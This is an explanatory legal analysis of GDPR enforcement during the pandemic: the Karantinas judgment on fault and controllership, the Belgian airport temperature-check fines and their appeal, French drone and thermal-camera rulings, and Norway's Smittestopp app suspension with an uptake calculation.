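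The Court rejected that reading for several reasons. None of the listed factors suggests that a controller can be liable without wrongful conduct. Article 83(3), which caps the total fine for linked infringements, refers only to controllers and processors that infringe the rules "intentionally or negligently". The GDPR lets member states set procedure and decide whether to fine public bodies, but gives them no similar freedom over the substantive conditions for a fine. And if some countries punished blameless controllers while others did not, protection and business costs would vary across the EU. The argument from the list of factors is the weakest, since the list's silence about strict liability is consistent with either reading. The argument from uniformity is stronger, although it shows only that the whole EU must have one rule, not which rule it should be.

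The Court ruled the same way on the same day in a German case, *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21). The Court's press release, *Administracinė bauda gali būti skirta tik už esant kaltei padarytą Bendrojo duomenų* (2023), covers both rulings.

The threshold for fault is low in practice. A controller is at fault if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct infringed the rules, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR. The Court took this standard from competition law. A controller can be at fault even if its management did not act or know about the conduct, so the centre could gain little by arguing that A.S. had exceeded their authority or that the director had not read the emails. The inspectorate had already found that the processing was intentional, so the ruling did not by itself undo the fines, but it did require the Vilnius court to check that the finding held for the centre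 in particular.

### Answering for a processor

If ITSS was only a processor, the centre could still be fined for what the company did, because a controller is responsible for processing that others carry out on its behalf. But the Court held that the controller is not responsible when the processor uses the data for its own purposes, departs from the framework the controller set, or processes the data in a way to which nobody could reasonably think the controller had agreed. The processor then becomes a controller itself for that processing.

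The possible outcomes for Karantinas, assuming in each case that the centre had not objected before the launch, are these:

| What the Vilnius court finds about ITSS | Position of the centre | Position of ITSS |
|---|---|---|
| It was a joint controller | Liable to a fine for its own part, if at fault | Liable to a fine for its own part, if at fault |
| It was a processor that kept to the centre's framework | Liable to a fine for ITSS's processing, if at fault | Answers only for duties that bind processors, such as security |
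| It was a processor that went beyond what the centre could be taken to accept | Not liable to a fine for that processing | Treated as a controller for that processing |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the rule on prior objection. A commissioning body that does not object before the launch counts as a controller, even if it never authorised the release. But the lack of authorisation might help it escape a fine if the developer's conduct went so far that nobody could reasonably infer the body's consent. The Court did not explain how the two tests fit together. A body would be unwise to rely on this uncertainty, especially if its staff had drafted the questions and its minister was trying to buy the product.

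No final ruling from the Lithuanian courts has surfaced, so the outcome of the case is unknown. The inspectorate's *Aktualių teismų sprendimų apibendrinimas už 2024 metus* (2026), a digest of notable court decisions from 2024, covers seven rulings by the Supreme Administrative Court, and Karantinas is not among them. The digest is a selection from a single year, so the case may have ended in Vilnius without an appeal, ended in another year, or still be pending. The Court of Justice's interpretation of the GDPR binds courts throughout the EU regardless of what happened to the €12,000 fine.

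### Was this a case about AI?

Elspeth Guild, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, thinks the judgment matters well beyond quarantine apps. In *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools* (2024), she describes it as the first time the Grand Chamber dealt with legal responsibility for the use of personal data by AI tools, though she acknowledges that the judgment never uses that term.

Karantinas collected answers and coordinates and passed them on. Nothing in the judgment suggests that it contained a trained model, ranked anyone or made predictions, and the Court called it a "mobile IT application". It was no more an AI tool, in the usual sense, than most contact-tracing apps were.

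Guild's account of the facts also contains some errors. There was no contract, although Guild describes one in which the company accepted that both sides were controllers, and says the ministry later terminated it. The privacy policy named both as controllers, and the centre ended a purchasing procedure. Guild notes the absence of a contract a page later, when summarising the Court's findings. Guild also writes that the Court held the centre to be a joint controller, but the Court only explained what joint control requires and left the Vilnius court to decide whether the centre was one.

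The legal argument is stronger than the label, because none of the Court's rules depends on how the software works. If an operation can count as processing whatever its purpose, then training a model on real patients' records is processing, just as testing an app with real phone numbers is. Guild draws this inference with little comment, and it seems sound. Guild also welcomes the judgment for placing responsibility on the organisation that commissions a tool rather than on the software itself, as some academic proposals would. An agency that tells a developer which patients a model should rank, and by what criteria, is in much the same position as the centre was when it drafted its questions.

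The comparison is weaker when an organisation buys a finished product. The Court relied on the centre's active role in setting the app's parameters, and a hospital that licenses an existing scoring model may have had no such role. The hospital still decides whether and why to run the model on its patients, so it would normally be the controller for that use. But it did not choose the vendor's training records, and under *Fashion ID* it would be responsible only for operations whose purposes and means it helped determine. Karantinas had no separate training stage, so the judgment offers no direct guidance on dividing responsibility between the vendor and the hospital. The AI Act makes a separate distinction between providers and deployers.

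### When a law names the controller

Article 4(7) allows EU or national law to name the controller when that law determines the purposes and means of processing. No statute named the controller of Karantinas, which is why the emails mattered so much.

The Court considered this possibility in *Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung* (C-638/23), decided in February 2025. Private companies working for the office of the provincial government of Tyrol, in Austria, had matched the national vaccination register with an index of patients, and the office had then sent letters encouraging vaccination to adults who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. One recipient complained, and Austria's data protection authority found that the office had no right to use the register. The office challenged this finding in court, and the country's highest administrative court referred the case to the Court of Justice on 23 August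 2023, according to the Court's *Eelotsusetaotluse kokkuvõte* (2023), an Estonian summary of the request.

A Tyrolean law named the office as controller, although the office was an administrative apparatus serving the provincial government and had no legal personality. The law did not list the specific operations the office was responsible for. The Austrian court also asked what should follow if the office had not itself decided on the purposes and means of the mailing.

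The Court held that the GDPR allows a statute to designate an entity as controller on two conditions. The entity must be able, under national law, to fulfil a controller's duties towards the people whose data are involved, and the law must establish, at least implicitly, the scope of the processing for which it is responsible. A statute can therefore settle who the controller is, which the privacy policy could not do for Karantinas. This helps someone who receives an unwanted letter, who can complain to the named office without first working out who in the government made the decision.

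Being named, or acting under official rules, does not make the processing lawful. Lithuania's energy regulator, for example, published a person's home address as the place where that person held a permit to generate electricity. It argued that government rules required it to publish the territory of each permit. In a June 2024 ruling included in the inspectorate's digest, the Supreme Administrative Court found that the rules did not specify how to describe the territory. The court held that the regulator, as controller, had to apply the rules in a way that revealed no more than necessary, and that a national rule providing for publication could not by itself make it compatible with the GDPR.

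### Questions for a body that commissions software

When a ministry, hospital or agency has ordered a tool from someone else, an assessor can begin with these questions and should ask for the correspondence as well as the signed documents.

- Does a law name the controller? If so, which processing does it cover, and can the named body actually answer a request from a member of the public?
- Whose task was the tool meant to serve, and who first asked for it?
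- Who chose the data fields, the wording of the questions and the people the tool would cover? Drafts and emails may show more than the specification.
- Who was entitled to give the developer instructions, and did anyone else do so?
- Who decided on the release date? If the commissioning body did not want the tool released, did it tell the developer so expressly, and can it prove that it did so beforehand?
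- Which organisations does the privacy policy name, and did each of them agree to appear there?
- May the developer use the data for anything besides this job, such as improving its other products?
- Did the testers use any real person's data, including their own colleagues' telephone numbers, and which other companies received copies?
- If the money runs out or the purchase falls through, who switches the tool off, and who decides what happens to the data already on the server?

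## Finding a valid legal basis: temperature cameras and drones

Once an assessor has identified the controller, the controller has to show which law allows the processing. For health data, it needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. Belgium's data protection authority found that two of the country's airports had neither when they began measuring passengers' temperatures with thermal cameras in June 2020, and it fined both. On appeal, its findings about the legal basis held up much better than the fines.

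### Two permissions for health data

Consent under Article 6(1)(a) is valid only if people give it freely, for a specific purpose, and can withdraw it later. Article 6(1)(c) covers processing that the law requires of the controller. Article 6(1)(e) covers processing needed for a task in the public interest or to exercise official authority that the law has given the controller. A laboratory that must report every positive test to a health agency has a legal obligation because it cannot choose whether to report. The agency that decides how to trace those patients' contacts is carrying out a public task.

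The exceptions in Article 9(2) include explicit consent, under point (a). Point (g) allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, point (h) for diagnosis, treatment and preventive medicine, and point (i) for public health, including protection against serious cross-border threats. Points (g) and (i) both depend on a law that contains specific safeguards. Point (h) can rest on a contract with a health professional instead, but whoever handles the data must owe a duty of professional secrecy or work under someone who does.

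A private company can often rely on its legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), for example to keep its premises safe, but Article 9 has no equivalent exception for health data. A shop may therefore have a legal basis for photographing its customers to prevent theft, but the same general interest in safety does not allow it to record their temperatures.

When processing is based on a legal obligation or a public task, Article 6(3) requires that basis to be laid down in EU law or the law of a member state to which the controller is subject. That law must state the purpose of the processing or, for a public task, the processing must be necessary for that task. The law must also pursue an aim in the public interest and be proportionate to it. Under Recital 41, it need not be an act of parliament unless the country's constitution requires one, but it should be clear and precise, and people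 should be able to foresee how it will apply to them.

These conditions make up for passengers' lack of choice. Passengers who have not agreed to a health check can at least look up the rule beforehand, see what will happen to their data and challenge the rule in court. They can do none of this if the rule exists only in an email from a ministry to an airport.

### Consent or public task for an official app

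The choice between consent and public task looked harder for contact-tracing apps than for temperature cameras at an airport, because in most countries installing an app was voluntary. The EDPB nevertheless preferred public task for health authorities with a legal mandate. One reason to agree is that a law can include safeguards that the author of a consent screen might leave out.

Another reason not to rely on consent is that Recital 43 of the GDPR treats it as unreliable where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, in particular where the controller is a public authority. People may not feel free to refuse when the health ministry asks for their help during an epidemic. Users can also withdraw consent at any time, which is awkward if the authority needs their records to warn other people.

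There is still a reasonable case for consent, the basis Poland's authority insisted on. A law takes time to pass, and a government with a safe majority can write a broad one and widen it later. Consent lets each user withdraw. If people can refuse the app without any disadvantage, their choice is about as free as any a ministry can offer.

The weakness of consent as a legal basis is that people must remain able to refuse freely. Once employers or restaurants start asking to see the app at the door, people no longer consent freely, and the ministry loses its legal basis even though it did nothing to cause this. A statute can forbid employers and restaurants to ask. That seems the better argument for the EDPB's position, and it holds even for people who distrust the government more than they distrust their employer.

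Apps also had to comply with Article 5(3) of the EU's *ePrivacy Directive*, which applies whenever somebody stores or reads information on a user's device, whether or not the information is personal. The user has to consent unless the operation is strictly necessary for a service that the user has expressly requested. A tracing app that reads its own saved identifiers to warn the user falls within that exception. If the same app also reads the phone's settings to compile usage statistics, it needs consent to do so, even where a statute provides the legal basis under the GDPR. The rule does not affect thermal cameras and drones because they do not read information from people's phones.

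### Temperature checks at two Belgian airports

On 4 April 2022 Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), ruled on temperature checks at Brussels Airport in *Décision quant au fond 48/2022* (2022) and at Brussels South Charleroi Airport in *Décision quant au fond 47/2022* (2022). Both airports began their checks on 15 June 2020 and looked for passengers with a temperature of about 38°C or more.

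The cameras at Brussels Airport stood outside the terminal entrance and ran from 4 a.m. to 10 p.m. Software turned the pictures into still photographs, with a green frame for passengers below 38°C and a red one for everybody else. The workstation kept only the last 15 images, in temporary memory, so that the operator could recognise a passenger with a red frame and ask them to walk past again. Children under six could enter whatever their temperature.

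A passenger with two red frames went to a medical room run by Ambuce Rescue Team, a private company. Its staff took the passenger's temperature with an ear thermometer, looked for symptoms and went through a questionnaire about current complaints and medical history, which the passenger signed. If they concluded that the passenger had COVID-19 symptoms, the passenger could not enter the terminal and received a document with their findings.

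The rescue company kept the questionnaires in ring binders. It also typed the details of passengers it rated as high-risk into a password-protected spreadsheet. At the end of each day, staff emailed the spreadsheet to a colleague, who added the details to a master file. The company's procedure included giving these passengers' names and flight numbers to their airlines. The company chose to keep the data for five years because passengers had that long to sue it.

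Charleroi airport kept much less data. Passengers and anyone accompanying them walked past two thermal cameras in a tent. Staff checked high readings with a forehead thermometer, and anyone with a second high reading went to the infirmary for an underarm reading. If that was also above 38°C, a firefighter asked about other symptoms and took no notes. The airport turned passengers away only if the firefighter suspected COVID-19 and their airline refused to carry people with a fever. A daily sheet listed the high temperatures without names, and staff destroyed the sheets every week. According to the APD, the airport had checked about 457,000 departing passengers by the end of October 2020.

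Neither Brussels Airport nor the rescue company disputed that the GDPR applied. The APD held that keeping a recognisable photograph, even briefly, was processing and that a body temperature was health data. It treated the airport as sole controller of the camera checks and both companies as joint controllers of the medical checks. Their contract made the rescue company solely responsible for the medical data, but the airport had commissioned the checks and decided what they would involve. The rescue company had decided exactly which data to collect and how long to keep them, and that airlines would receive some of them.

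### Why a government protocol was not enough

Brussels Airport did not say in its written defence which ground in Article 6 it relied on. At the hearing in September 2021, eight months after it had stopped the checks, it cited the public task ground and the exception for substantial public interest. Charleroi claimed a legal obligation. Public task and legal obligation differ in how much choice they leave the controller, but both require a law that satisfies Article 6(3). To meet that requirement, both airports relied mainly on the same document.

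That document was a protocol for commercial passenger aviation, which the federal mobility department issued on 11 June 2020 after consulting the industry. The APD readily accepted that fighting COVID-19 was a substantial public interest, but it rejected the protocol as a legal basis because it was not binding in Belgian law. Belgium's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, had explained in an April 2021 opinion that if such protocols had no regulatory force, nobody had to obey them, and if they did, their contents belonged in an order from the competent authority.

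The airport could not have read that opinion in June 2020, so the opinion alone would be a harsh reason for a fine. But the airport had reached much the same conclusion itself. Its impact assessment listed the lack of a legal framework among the risks and rated the impact "critical". It recorded that "no law exists that obligates or allows airports to check the temperature" of passengers. The first version the inspectors received offered no solution. A later version cited a ministerial decree, the national crisis centre's list of frequently asked questions and the protocol.

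The airport also cited other texts, none of which mentioned temperature checks. Its operating licence made it responsible for safety and security on the ground, and it argued that measuring temperatures was the only way to meet that duty in a pandemic. The ministerial decree and the civil-protection law behind it gave the government general emergency powers. In October 2020, the Council of State had accepted those powers as a basis for emergency measures, but that case was about closing bars and restaurants, and nobody had raised the GDPR.

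In the APD's view, the protocol would not have provided a legal basis even if it had been binding, because it did not order Brussels Airport to check temperatures. The June version recorded that Charleroi had decided on temperature checks at the request of its airlines and did not mention Brussels Airport. The July version added that Brussels Airport had informed the department of a decision to introduce them. The airport also ended the checks on its own initiative in January 2021.

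This part of the decision seems at odds with the APD's finding that the airport was a controller, which relied on wording in the same protocol that required every airport operator to carry out the health measures. The two findings can be reconciled, because the protocol left airports free to check temperatures without processing personal data and so did not impose this particular system. Still, an airport manager who read in an official document that operators "must" implement its measures had some reason to feel obliged. The Brussels Times, in *Brussels Airport to contest €200,000 Data Protection Authority fine*, quotes the company's complaint that one federal department had imposed the rules and another was now punishing it for following them. The complaint does not mention the workshops where the airport had helped the mobility department write the chapter on temperature checks.

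The APD then examined the texts' content, in case a court viewed their status more favorably, and found four defects.

- The purpose was unclear. The decree aimed to limit the spread of the virus, while the protocol's title referred to restarting passenger flights. Without a settled purpose, nobody can say which data are necessary for it.
- The main features of the processing were missing. Airports could choose the equipment, decide whether to record anything and set their own storage periods, and Belgian airports did in fact run the checks differently.
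- Passengers could not foresee what would happen. The protocol did not explain the second check or the consequences of refusing, and the department put it on its website only after it had taken effect.
- There were no adequate safeguards. Nothing in the texts prevented Brussels Airport from ordering a camera system with a one-terabyte hard disk, or the rescue company from keeping medical questionnaires for five years.

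It is unclear how much these defects would matter in another country. Recital 45 of the GDPR says only that the law "could" specify details such as storage periods and recipients. The stricter requirement that the law must fix the essential elements comes largely from Article 22 of the Belgian constitution, which also reserves them for formal legislation. The APD also relied on *Privacy International* (2020), in which the Court of Justice required clear, precise and legally binding rules, especially for sensitive data. That case concerned the bulk transfer of communications data to intelligence agencies, which is far more intrusive than a temperature check. EU countries all need some binding text, but one with a less strict constitution might accept a ministerial order with fewer details.

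Charleroi instead argued that the inspectors were misusing their powers, because their attack on the decree and the protocol was really a challenge to the government's rules. The APD answered that it was judging the airport's processing. If the rule behind the processing falls short of the GDPR, the authority can find the processing unlawful and leave the rule in force. The controller then bears the consequences of the legislator's carelessness. This is hard on a small organisation without lawyers, but it follows from the GDPR, which makes the controller responsible for having a valid legal basis from the first day.

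The APD declined to decide whether temperature checks were medically useful. It held that the need for them had to be clear from the legal basis, and it quoted a sentence in the protocol as evidence against that need. The sentence said that the EU's aviation-safety and disease-control agencies did not recommend measuring temperatures. This evidence is weaker than the APD suggested, because the sentence refers to temperature measurements that would let passengers travel with an "immunity passport", and the passage then says that new recommendations will follow if a suitable test becomes available. The sentence may have been a garbled comment on tests for immunity.

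The companies offered some evidence that the checks were necessary. The airport pointed to 65 other airports with similar systems, the absence of rapid tests and the queues that manual readings would have caused. The rescue company cited the aviation-safety agency and a study from Taiwan to argue that such checks detected 32.7% of infections. At that rate, the checks would have missed about two in three infected passengers. But the finding on necessity did not depend only on the disputed sentence, because none of the Belgian texts gave any reason for using the questionnaires or storing them. The companies justified the medical check solely by the aviation-safety agency's guidelines, which, like the protocol, are not a law.

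### Impact assessments, notices and fines

The assessment in which Brussels Airport admitted the lack of a legal framework did not cover the medical room, which handled the scheme's most sensitive data. According to the EDPB's summary, *Temperature checks at Brussels Airport (Belgium)* (2022), the APD regarded the questionnaires and their five-year storage as large-scale processing of health data, so the controllers should have assessed the risks but had not.

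Inspectors alleged that Charleroi airport carried out no assessment before it started checking temperatures. The EDPB's *Temperature checks at Brussels South Charleroi Airport (Belgium)* (2022) reports a final finding that the assessment was of poor quality. It also lists shortcomings in the airport's record of its processing activities and in how it limited the purposes of the data.

Both airports also told passengers too little. Brussels Airport's privacy policy did not mention a legal basis, possibly because the airport chose one only when it had to defend itself. The APD's inspectors noted that the policy did not give a clear storage period or mention the right to complain to the authority or the consequences of refusing to give data. They also objected that the airport's house rules called the medical staff "independent experts" although the airport was paying their employer.

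The APD fined Brussels Airport €200,000, the rescue company €20,000 and Charleroi €100,000, and reprimanded all three. The EDPB's summaries misdate both decisions to 4 April 2020, before the cameras were running.

### What the Market Court annulled

On 7 December 2022, the Market Court, a division of the Brussels Court of Appeal, reduced or annulled the fines of all three companies. It ruled on Charleroi's challenge in case 2022/AR/556 and on those of Brussels Airport and the rescue company in joined cases 2022/AR/560 and 564. The APD's *Rapport annuel 2022* records that the court upheld the findings of violations by both airports, including the lack of a valid legal basis. The court partly annulled the decisions because the APD had not taken enough account of mitigating circumstances when it considered whether a fine was needed.

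The Market Court can replace or annul an authority's decision. It cut Charleroi's fine to €25,000, a quarter of the original. It annulled the decision completely for the rescue company but only partially for the airport, according to a note at the head of the Dutch version, the Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit's *Beslissing ten gronde 48/2022* (2022).

It is not obvious why the court treated the company differently. The company had complained to the APD that the inspectors' report contained no finding against it on the legal basis, so it never had a clear charge to answer. The APD replied that the report did contain one. In the same judgment, the court held that the APD's decision-making chamber is not confined to what an inspection report contains, so the complaint cannot have succeeded simply on the ground that the report lacked a finding. The company might still have persuaded the court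 that it had too little warning of the charges. The court annulled other APD decisions on that ground in 2022, but the annual report does not list the company's case among them.

The APD reports that the court reduced or annulled each party's fine, so Brussels Airport did not have to pay the original €200,000. Neither the annual report nor the EDPB's summary gives a new figure or states that the airport's fine was annulled.

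### Drones and school cameras in France

French judges reached a similar legal conclusion almost two years before the Belgian decisions, while the devices were still in use. On 18 May 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered the state to stop using drones to monitor compliance with the lockdown rules in Paris. The police had said that the drones flew at 80 to 100 metres, recorded nothing and were used only to spot gatherings. But the drones had a zoom and could fly lower, and no technical safeguard prevented them from filming people closely enough to identify them. The judge therefore treated the flights as processing of personal data.

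Police surveillance of this kind falls under a separate EU directive on law enforcement, not the GDPR. French law required the state to authorise the processing by regulation, after an opinion from the national data protection authority, the CNIL, and it had not done so. The judge allowed the state to resume the flights if it either adopted the regulation or equipped the drones so that nobody could be identified from the images.

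The interior ministry tried to solve the problem by developing software to blur people in the pictures, but the drones could not blur images themselves, so they still collected and transmitted clear ones first. On 12 January 2021 the CNIL reprimanded the ministry and ordered it to stop flying drones that capture personal data until a legal framework allowed it. The CNIL has no power to fine the state, but a binding order was probably more useful here than a fine, which would only have moved money from one part of the state to another.

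The Conseil d'État ruled on thermal cameras on 26 June 2020, in a case against the town of Lisses, south of Paris. The town had installed a fixed camera in a municipal building and given its staff portable ones to check pupils and employees in schools. The court let the fixed camera stay because people could choose whether to use it, it showed them their own result without anyone's help, and it didn't store or share the result.

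The court ordered the town to stop using the portable cameras. Staff pointed them at children and acted on the readings, and the people checked had not validly consented. The APD later supported its own reasoning by quoting the court's finding that the substantial public interest exception could not apply, because no text governed the use of the cameras or specified the public interest that might make them necessary.

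The distinction between the two types of camera needs more care since 2023, when the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the Czech certificate app that displaying personal data is processing even if nothing is stored. The Lisses camera probably still falls outside the GDPR, because the app showed people's names, whereas the camera showed a temperature that only the passer-by read. That would be much harder to argue if a guard were watching the same screen.

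### Checking the Brussels Airport scheme ground by ground

An assessor at Brussels Airport in the summer of 2020 could have tested the scheme against every plausible legal ground, as the table below does. The APD ruled only on the two grounds that the airport invoked, the public task and substantial public interest. Its inspectors had found that the public-health exception did not apply either. The other rows follow from the wording of the GDPR.

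| Possible ground | Does it cover the checks? |
|---|---|
| Consent, Article 6(1)(a) | No. Passengers who expect to miss their flight if they refuse do not agree freely. |
| Legal obligation, Article 6(1)(c) | No. No binding law required the checks. |
| Public task, Article 6(1)(e) | No. The licence gave the airport a general duty of safety, but no law connected that duty with collecting health data. |
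| Legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f) | Perhaps, for a private operator, but Article 9 has no matching exception. |
| Explicit consent, Article 9(2)(a) | No, for the same reason as ordinary consent. |
| Substantial public interest, Article 9(2)(g) | No. The aim qualified, but there was no law with suitable safeguards. |
| Medical care, Article 9(2)(h) | Not for security staff at the cameras. Doubtful for the medical room, where the examination served to decide who could enter and not to treat anyone. |
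| Public health, Article 9(2)(i) | No. This also requires a law with safeguards. |

Every legal basis that might have suited an airport depended on a legal text that did not exist. The government could have adopted one quickly because the GDPR does not require an act of parliament, although the Belgian constitution would have required formal legislation for the essential elements. The text would have had to state the purpose of the checks, the temperature that triggers a second check, the questions medical staff may ask and what happens to anyone who refuses. It would also have had to name the controller and the permitted recipients of the data, and set a storage period and an end date. It would have had to be public before the first passenger reached the cameras.

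With such a law in place, the camera check would have had a fair chance of being lawful, because the workstation discarded its photographs almost at once and the operator needed them only to call a passenger back. The questionnaires would still have been a problem, because the rescue company kept them for five years to protect itself against lawsuits. That purpose has little to do with public health or restarting flights, so the law would have had to justify the retention separately.

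The airport could also have avoided most of the problem by using a check that involved no personal data, and the APD's inspectors criticised it for not doing so. If a member of staff reads a thermometer, lets the passenger through or turns them away, and writes nothing down, the GDPR may not apply, because there is no automated system and no file. The airport objected that manual checks would cause dangerous queues at the entrance. It could have reduced much of this risk by keeping the cameras for the initial screening and dropping the written questionnaire, as Charleroi did, though the cameras would still have needed a law.

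## Testing necessity and proportionality: Norway's contact-tracing app

Norway had the kind of law the Belgian airports lacked. Its government adopted a regulation for a national contact-tracing app, Smittestopp ("infection stop"), on 27 March 2020, and the app launched on 16 April. Two months later, Norway's data protection authority announced that it intended to ban the app anyway, because the benefit no longer justified the intrusion on users' privacy.

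The authority, Datatilsynet, gave its reasons in a 20-page notice to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, *Varsel om vedtak om midlertidig forbud mot å behandle personopplysninger* (2020). It said that such an intrusive measure would normally need an act of parliament, but it accepted a regulation because of the emergency. It still had to check whether the intrusion was proportionate, because having a law in place does not make it so.

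### The steps of the test

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR allows a controller to process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a public authority interfere with private life only in accordance with the law and where necessary for an aim such as protecting health. Section 102 of Norway's constitution also protects private life. The national human rights institution, NIM (2020), cited these rules in a letter to the health ministry and the institute the day after the app launched.

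Authorities and courts word the resulting test in different ways, but it usually has these steps:

1. Legitimate aim. The controller needs a specific purpose that can justify an intrusion on privacy.
2. Effectiveness. The tool has to contribute to that purpose in practice.
3. No less intrusive means. If another method would do the job about as well with less data, the controller has to use it.
4. Fair balance. A useful tool with no gentler alternative still fails if it costs people more than it gains.
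5. Review. The controller repeats the other steps as circumstances change, because the processing has to be lawful on every day that it continues.

A tool with several purposes must be necessary and proportionate for each of them. The controller must supply evidence of this, and the Norwegian authority demanded better evidence the more intrusive the tool was.

### An app that collected data before it could warn anyone

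The institute (NIPH in English, FHI in Norwegian) developed Smittestopp with the research laboratory Simula, according to Porter's *Norway contact tracing app temporarily banned*. The app continuously recorded the phone's GPS position, altitude and speed. It also recorded Bluetooth contacts with other phones that had the app. About once an hour it uploaded this data to a central server, which kept it for up to 30 days under an identifier linked to the user's telephone number. The server therefore held records of every active user's movements, whether or not the user was infected.

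The institute wanted the data for two main purposes: to trace the contacts of infected people and warn them by text message, and to analyse the population's movements to see whether infection-control measures were working. Users had to accept both purposes to use the app.

FHI released the app's functions in stages. Its impact assessment, *DPIA Smittestopp* (2020), gives 16 April as the start of data collection and 27 April as the start of a trial of tracing and warnings. It scheduled anonymisation and analysis for mid-May and automatic nationwide warnings for late May or early June. By mid-June the warnings still worked only in the three trial municipalities, Drammen, Trondheim and Tromsø. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021), a study in the Oslo Law Review, counts 353 other municipalities whose residents supplied data that could not yet produce a warning.

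The authority sent its notice on 12 June and gave the institute until 23 June to comment. The institute announced on 15 June that it would delete all the data, and it stopped collecting data the next day. By its own count, people had downloaded the app 1.6 million times and almost 600,000 were actively sharing data. The institute's director-general, Camilla Stoltenberg, disagreed with the authority and warned that stopping would weaken Norway's preparedness for new outbreaks (NIPH, 2020).

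The authority imposed the temporary ban in July, after data collection had already stopped. The EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020) summarises its grounds, which were much the same as in June. The institute had not documented the app's benefit or shown that the app needed GPS, few people used it, and Norway had few infections.

### A good aim and very little evidence

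Nobody disputed the aim of fighting the epidemic. In its memorandum on the regulation, *kgl. res. 27. mars digital smittesporing*, the government expected the app to take over much of the slow work of tracing contacts manually. It also expected to lift general restrictions earlier, because tracing is more targeted. The authority agreed that digital tracing could be a relevant and proportionate measure in a crisis.

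The institute was less clear about which purpose was primary. Its impact assessment treated tracing and warning as the main purpose. Its public description of the app, *Digital smittesporing med Smittestopp*, began with anonymous data on how groups move and mentioned warnings as planned for later. The choice affects the rest of the test because the two purposes need different data and different numbers of users.

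The evidence on tracing came from 28 people in the trial municipalities, for whom the institute had compared the app's results with those of the municipal tracing teams. Several were already in quarantine and the teams already knew about others, so the institute saw no point in sending them text messages. It admitted it had too little data to adjust the algorithm that decided who counted as a close contact.

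With so few infections in Norway, the app had few cases to detect. The institute estimated that between 50 and 550 people in the country were infected at the time. About 11% of the population used the app, which suggests that between 6 and 60 users were infected nationwide, most of them probably outside the trial municipalities.

The institute had no evidence to support the analysis of movements when it answered the authority's questions on 1 June, because it had not finished the software for anonymising and analysing the data. The Oslo Law Review study puts the unused material at 9 billion GPS positions from three weeks. According to DataGuidance's *Norway* (2020), the institute later rejected the claim that it had no solution for anonymising data in its formal reply, and by mid-June it had published a first result, which showed that people had begun to keep less distance from each other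 around 10 May. This suggests that the analysis was closer to working than the notice implied, but the result came two months after the institute had started collecting the data.

### The uptake arithmetic

A contact-tracing app can register a meeting only if both people are running it. If a share *p* of the population runs the app and people meet at random, an infected person and the person they meet each have a chance *p* of running it. The app therefore covers *p*² of all contacts, so doubling the number of users quadruples the coverage.

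On 3 June 2020, Smittestopp had 592,924 active users in a population of 5,372,355, so *p* was 11.0% and the app could cover about 1.2% of contacts. The authority preferred a figure of just under 14%, which counts only people over 16 and means the app could cover about 2% of contacts within that age group.

Phones also miss some contacts. Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, used anonymised contact data from Smittestopp to estimate that the app detected about 80% of encounters between two phones running it. The table's last column applies that rate to every row for comparison, although the researchers measured it only for the Norwegian app. The row for England and Wales uses the number of regular users in late 2020, which was high by European standards.

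| Case | Share running the app (*p*) | Contacts covered (*p*²) | Contacts detected, at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, active users in June 2020 | 11.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Norway, if every download had been an active user | 29.8% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| England and Wales, late 2020 | 28% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| The Norwegian institute's target | 60% | 36% | 29% |

Downloads are therefore a poor measure of uptake. Norway's app had 1.6 million downloads, about 2.7 times its 600,000 active users. If every download had stayed in use, coverage would have been about seven times as great.

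The formula is a simplification because people spend much of their time with family and colleagues, who may well make the same choice about an app. Real coverage was therefore probably somewhat higher than *p*². The rate is also higher for someone who already runs the app, because a proportion *p* of the people they meet run it too. An infected Norwegian user could have expected the app to cover 11% of their contacts.

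An expert group that the health ministry had appointed to examine the app's code estimated that contact tracing needed well over half the population to use the app, while 10% might be enough for analysing movements. By these estimates, Norway had enough users to analyse movements, although the software for that was unfinished. It had far too few for contact tracing, which was probably why most people had signed up.

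### Did it need GPS and a central server?

The institute argued that GPS made tracing more precise because Bluetooth alone did not show how long a contact lasted. This is odd, since the app's Bluetooth records included the start and end of each contact, although sleeping phones could leave gaps. A more basic problem was that GPS was too imprecise for the institute's definition of a close contact, which was someone within two metres for at least 15 minutes. The expert group noted that GPS is usually accurate only to between three and ten metres and works best outdoors.

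The expert group thought the institute had few good alternatives when the project started in March. Apple and Google then announced their system, and by June the group considered storage on users' own phones a realistic option. The authority added that at least 13 EU countries had developed Bluetooth-only apps. It concluded that Bluetooth was sufficient.

This was a weak inference in June 2020, when the other countries' apps were as new as Smittestopp and nobody had shown that they worked. Later evidence supports it much better. Elmokashfi and colleagues calculated a detection rate of about 80% from Bluetooth records alone. Some of these researchers worked at Simula, the app's co-developer, so they had no obvious reason to play down the value of its GPS data.

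Their figures give more support to the central server. An iPhone running Smittestopp detected another iPhone only 54% of the time. The server combined the records of both phones, so it missed a contact only if both phones failed to detect each other. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is 0.46 × 0.46, or about 21%, and the detection rate rises to 79%. Storing everybody's contacts centrally therefore had a measurable benefit with the technology available that spring. The Apple-Google system promised better Bluetooth detection without central storage.

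The institute also pointed out that the EDPB had accepted centralised tracing. The authority replied that the institute had misread the guidelines, under which contact records should stay on the phone until the user has tested positive and agreed to upload them. Smittestopp routinely uploaded every user's contact records. It also recorded Bluetooth contacts up to about ten metres away, in case the definition of a close contact changed.

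Analysing the population's movements requires some location data, but the expert group suggested that phones could summarise their own data and add random noise before uploading anything, a technique known as differential privacy. Norway had also been modelling movement with data from mobile operators since February, and a new emergency register gave the institute daily figures on infections, hospital admissions and deaths. These sources could not replace every analysis planned for Smittestopp, but they reduced the need for the app.

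The easiest improvement would have been to let users choose each purpose separately. The EDPB's guidelines required this, and the expert group expected that it would lead more people to install the app. In June 2020 the Norwegian parliament decided that the next version must separate the purposes.

### Weighing the benefit against the intrusion

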